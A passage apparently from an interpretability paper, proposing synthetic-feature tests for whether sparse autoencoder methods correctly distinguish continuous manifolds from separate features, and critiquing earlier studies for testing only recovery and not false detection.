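The researcher would match the artificial features to the real ones in frequency and strength, train the same type of SAE on each data set, group the atoms the same way, and count how often the method identified the structure correctly.

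The 48 artificial shapes of Bhalla and colleagues come fairly close, since they have a known structure and pass through a trained SAE. But because all of them are continuous, the test can measure how often the method recovers a real manifold, not how often it would report one when the features are separate. Meehl and Golden's early simulations had the corresponding weakness, because nearly all their samples contained a category.

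Michaud and colleagues combined a manifold with separate features, but they only calculated how an ideal SAE would distribute its atoms, without training one. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, which helps check whether any direction would look equally clean but doesn't test whether a group of clean neurons covers a continuum.
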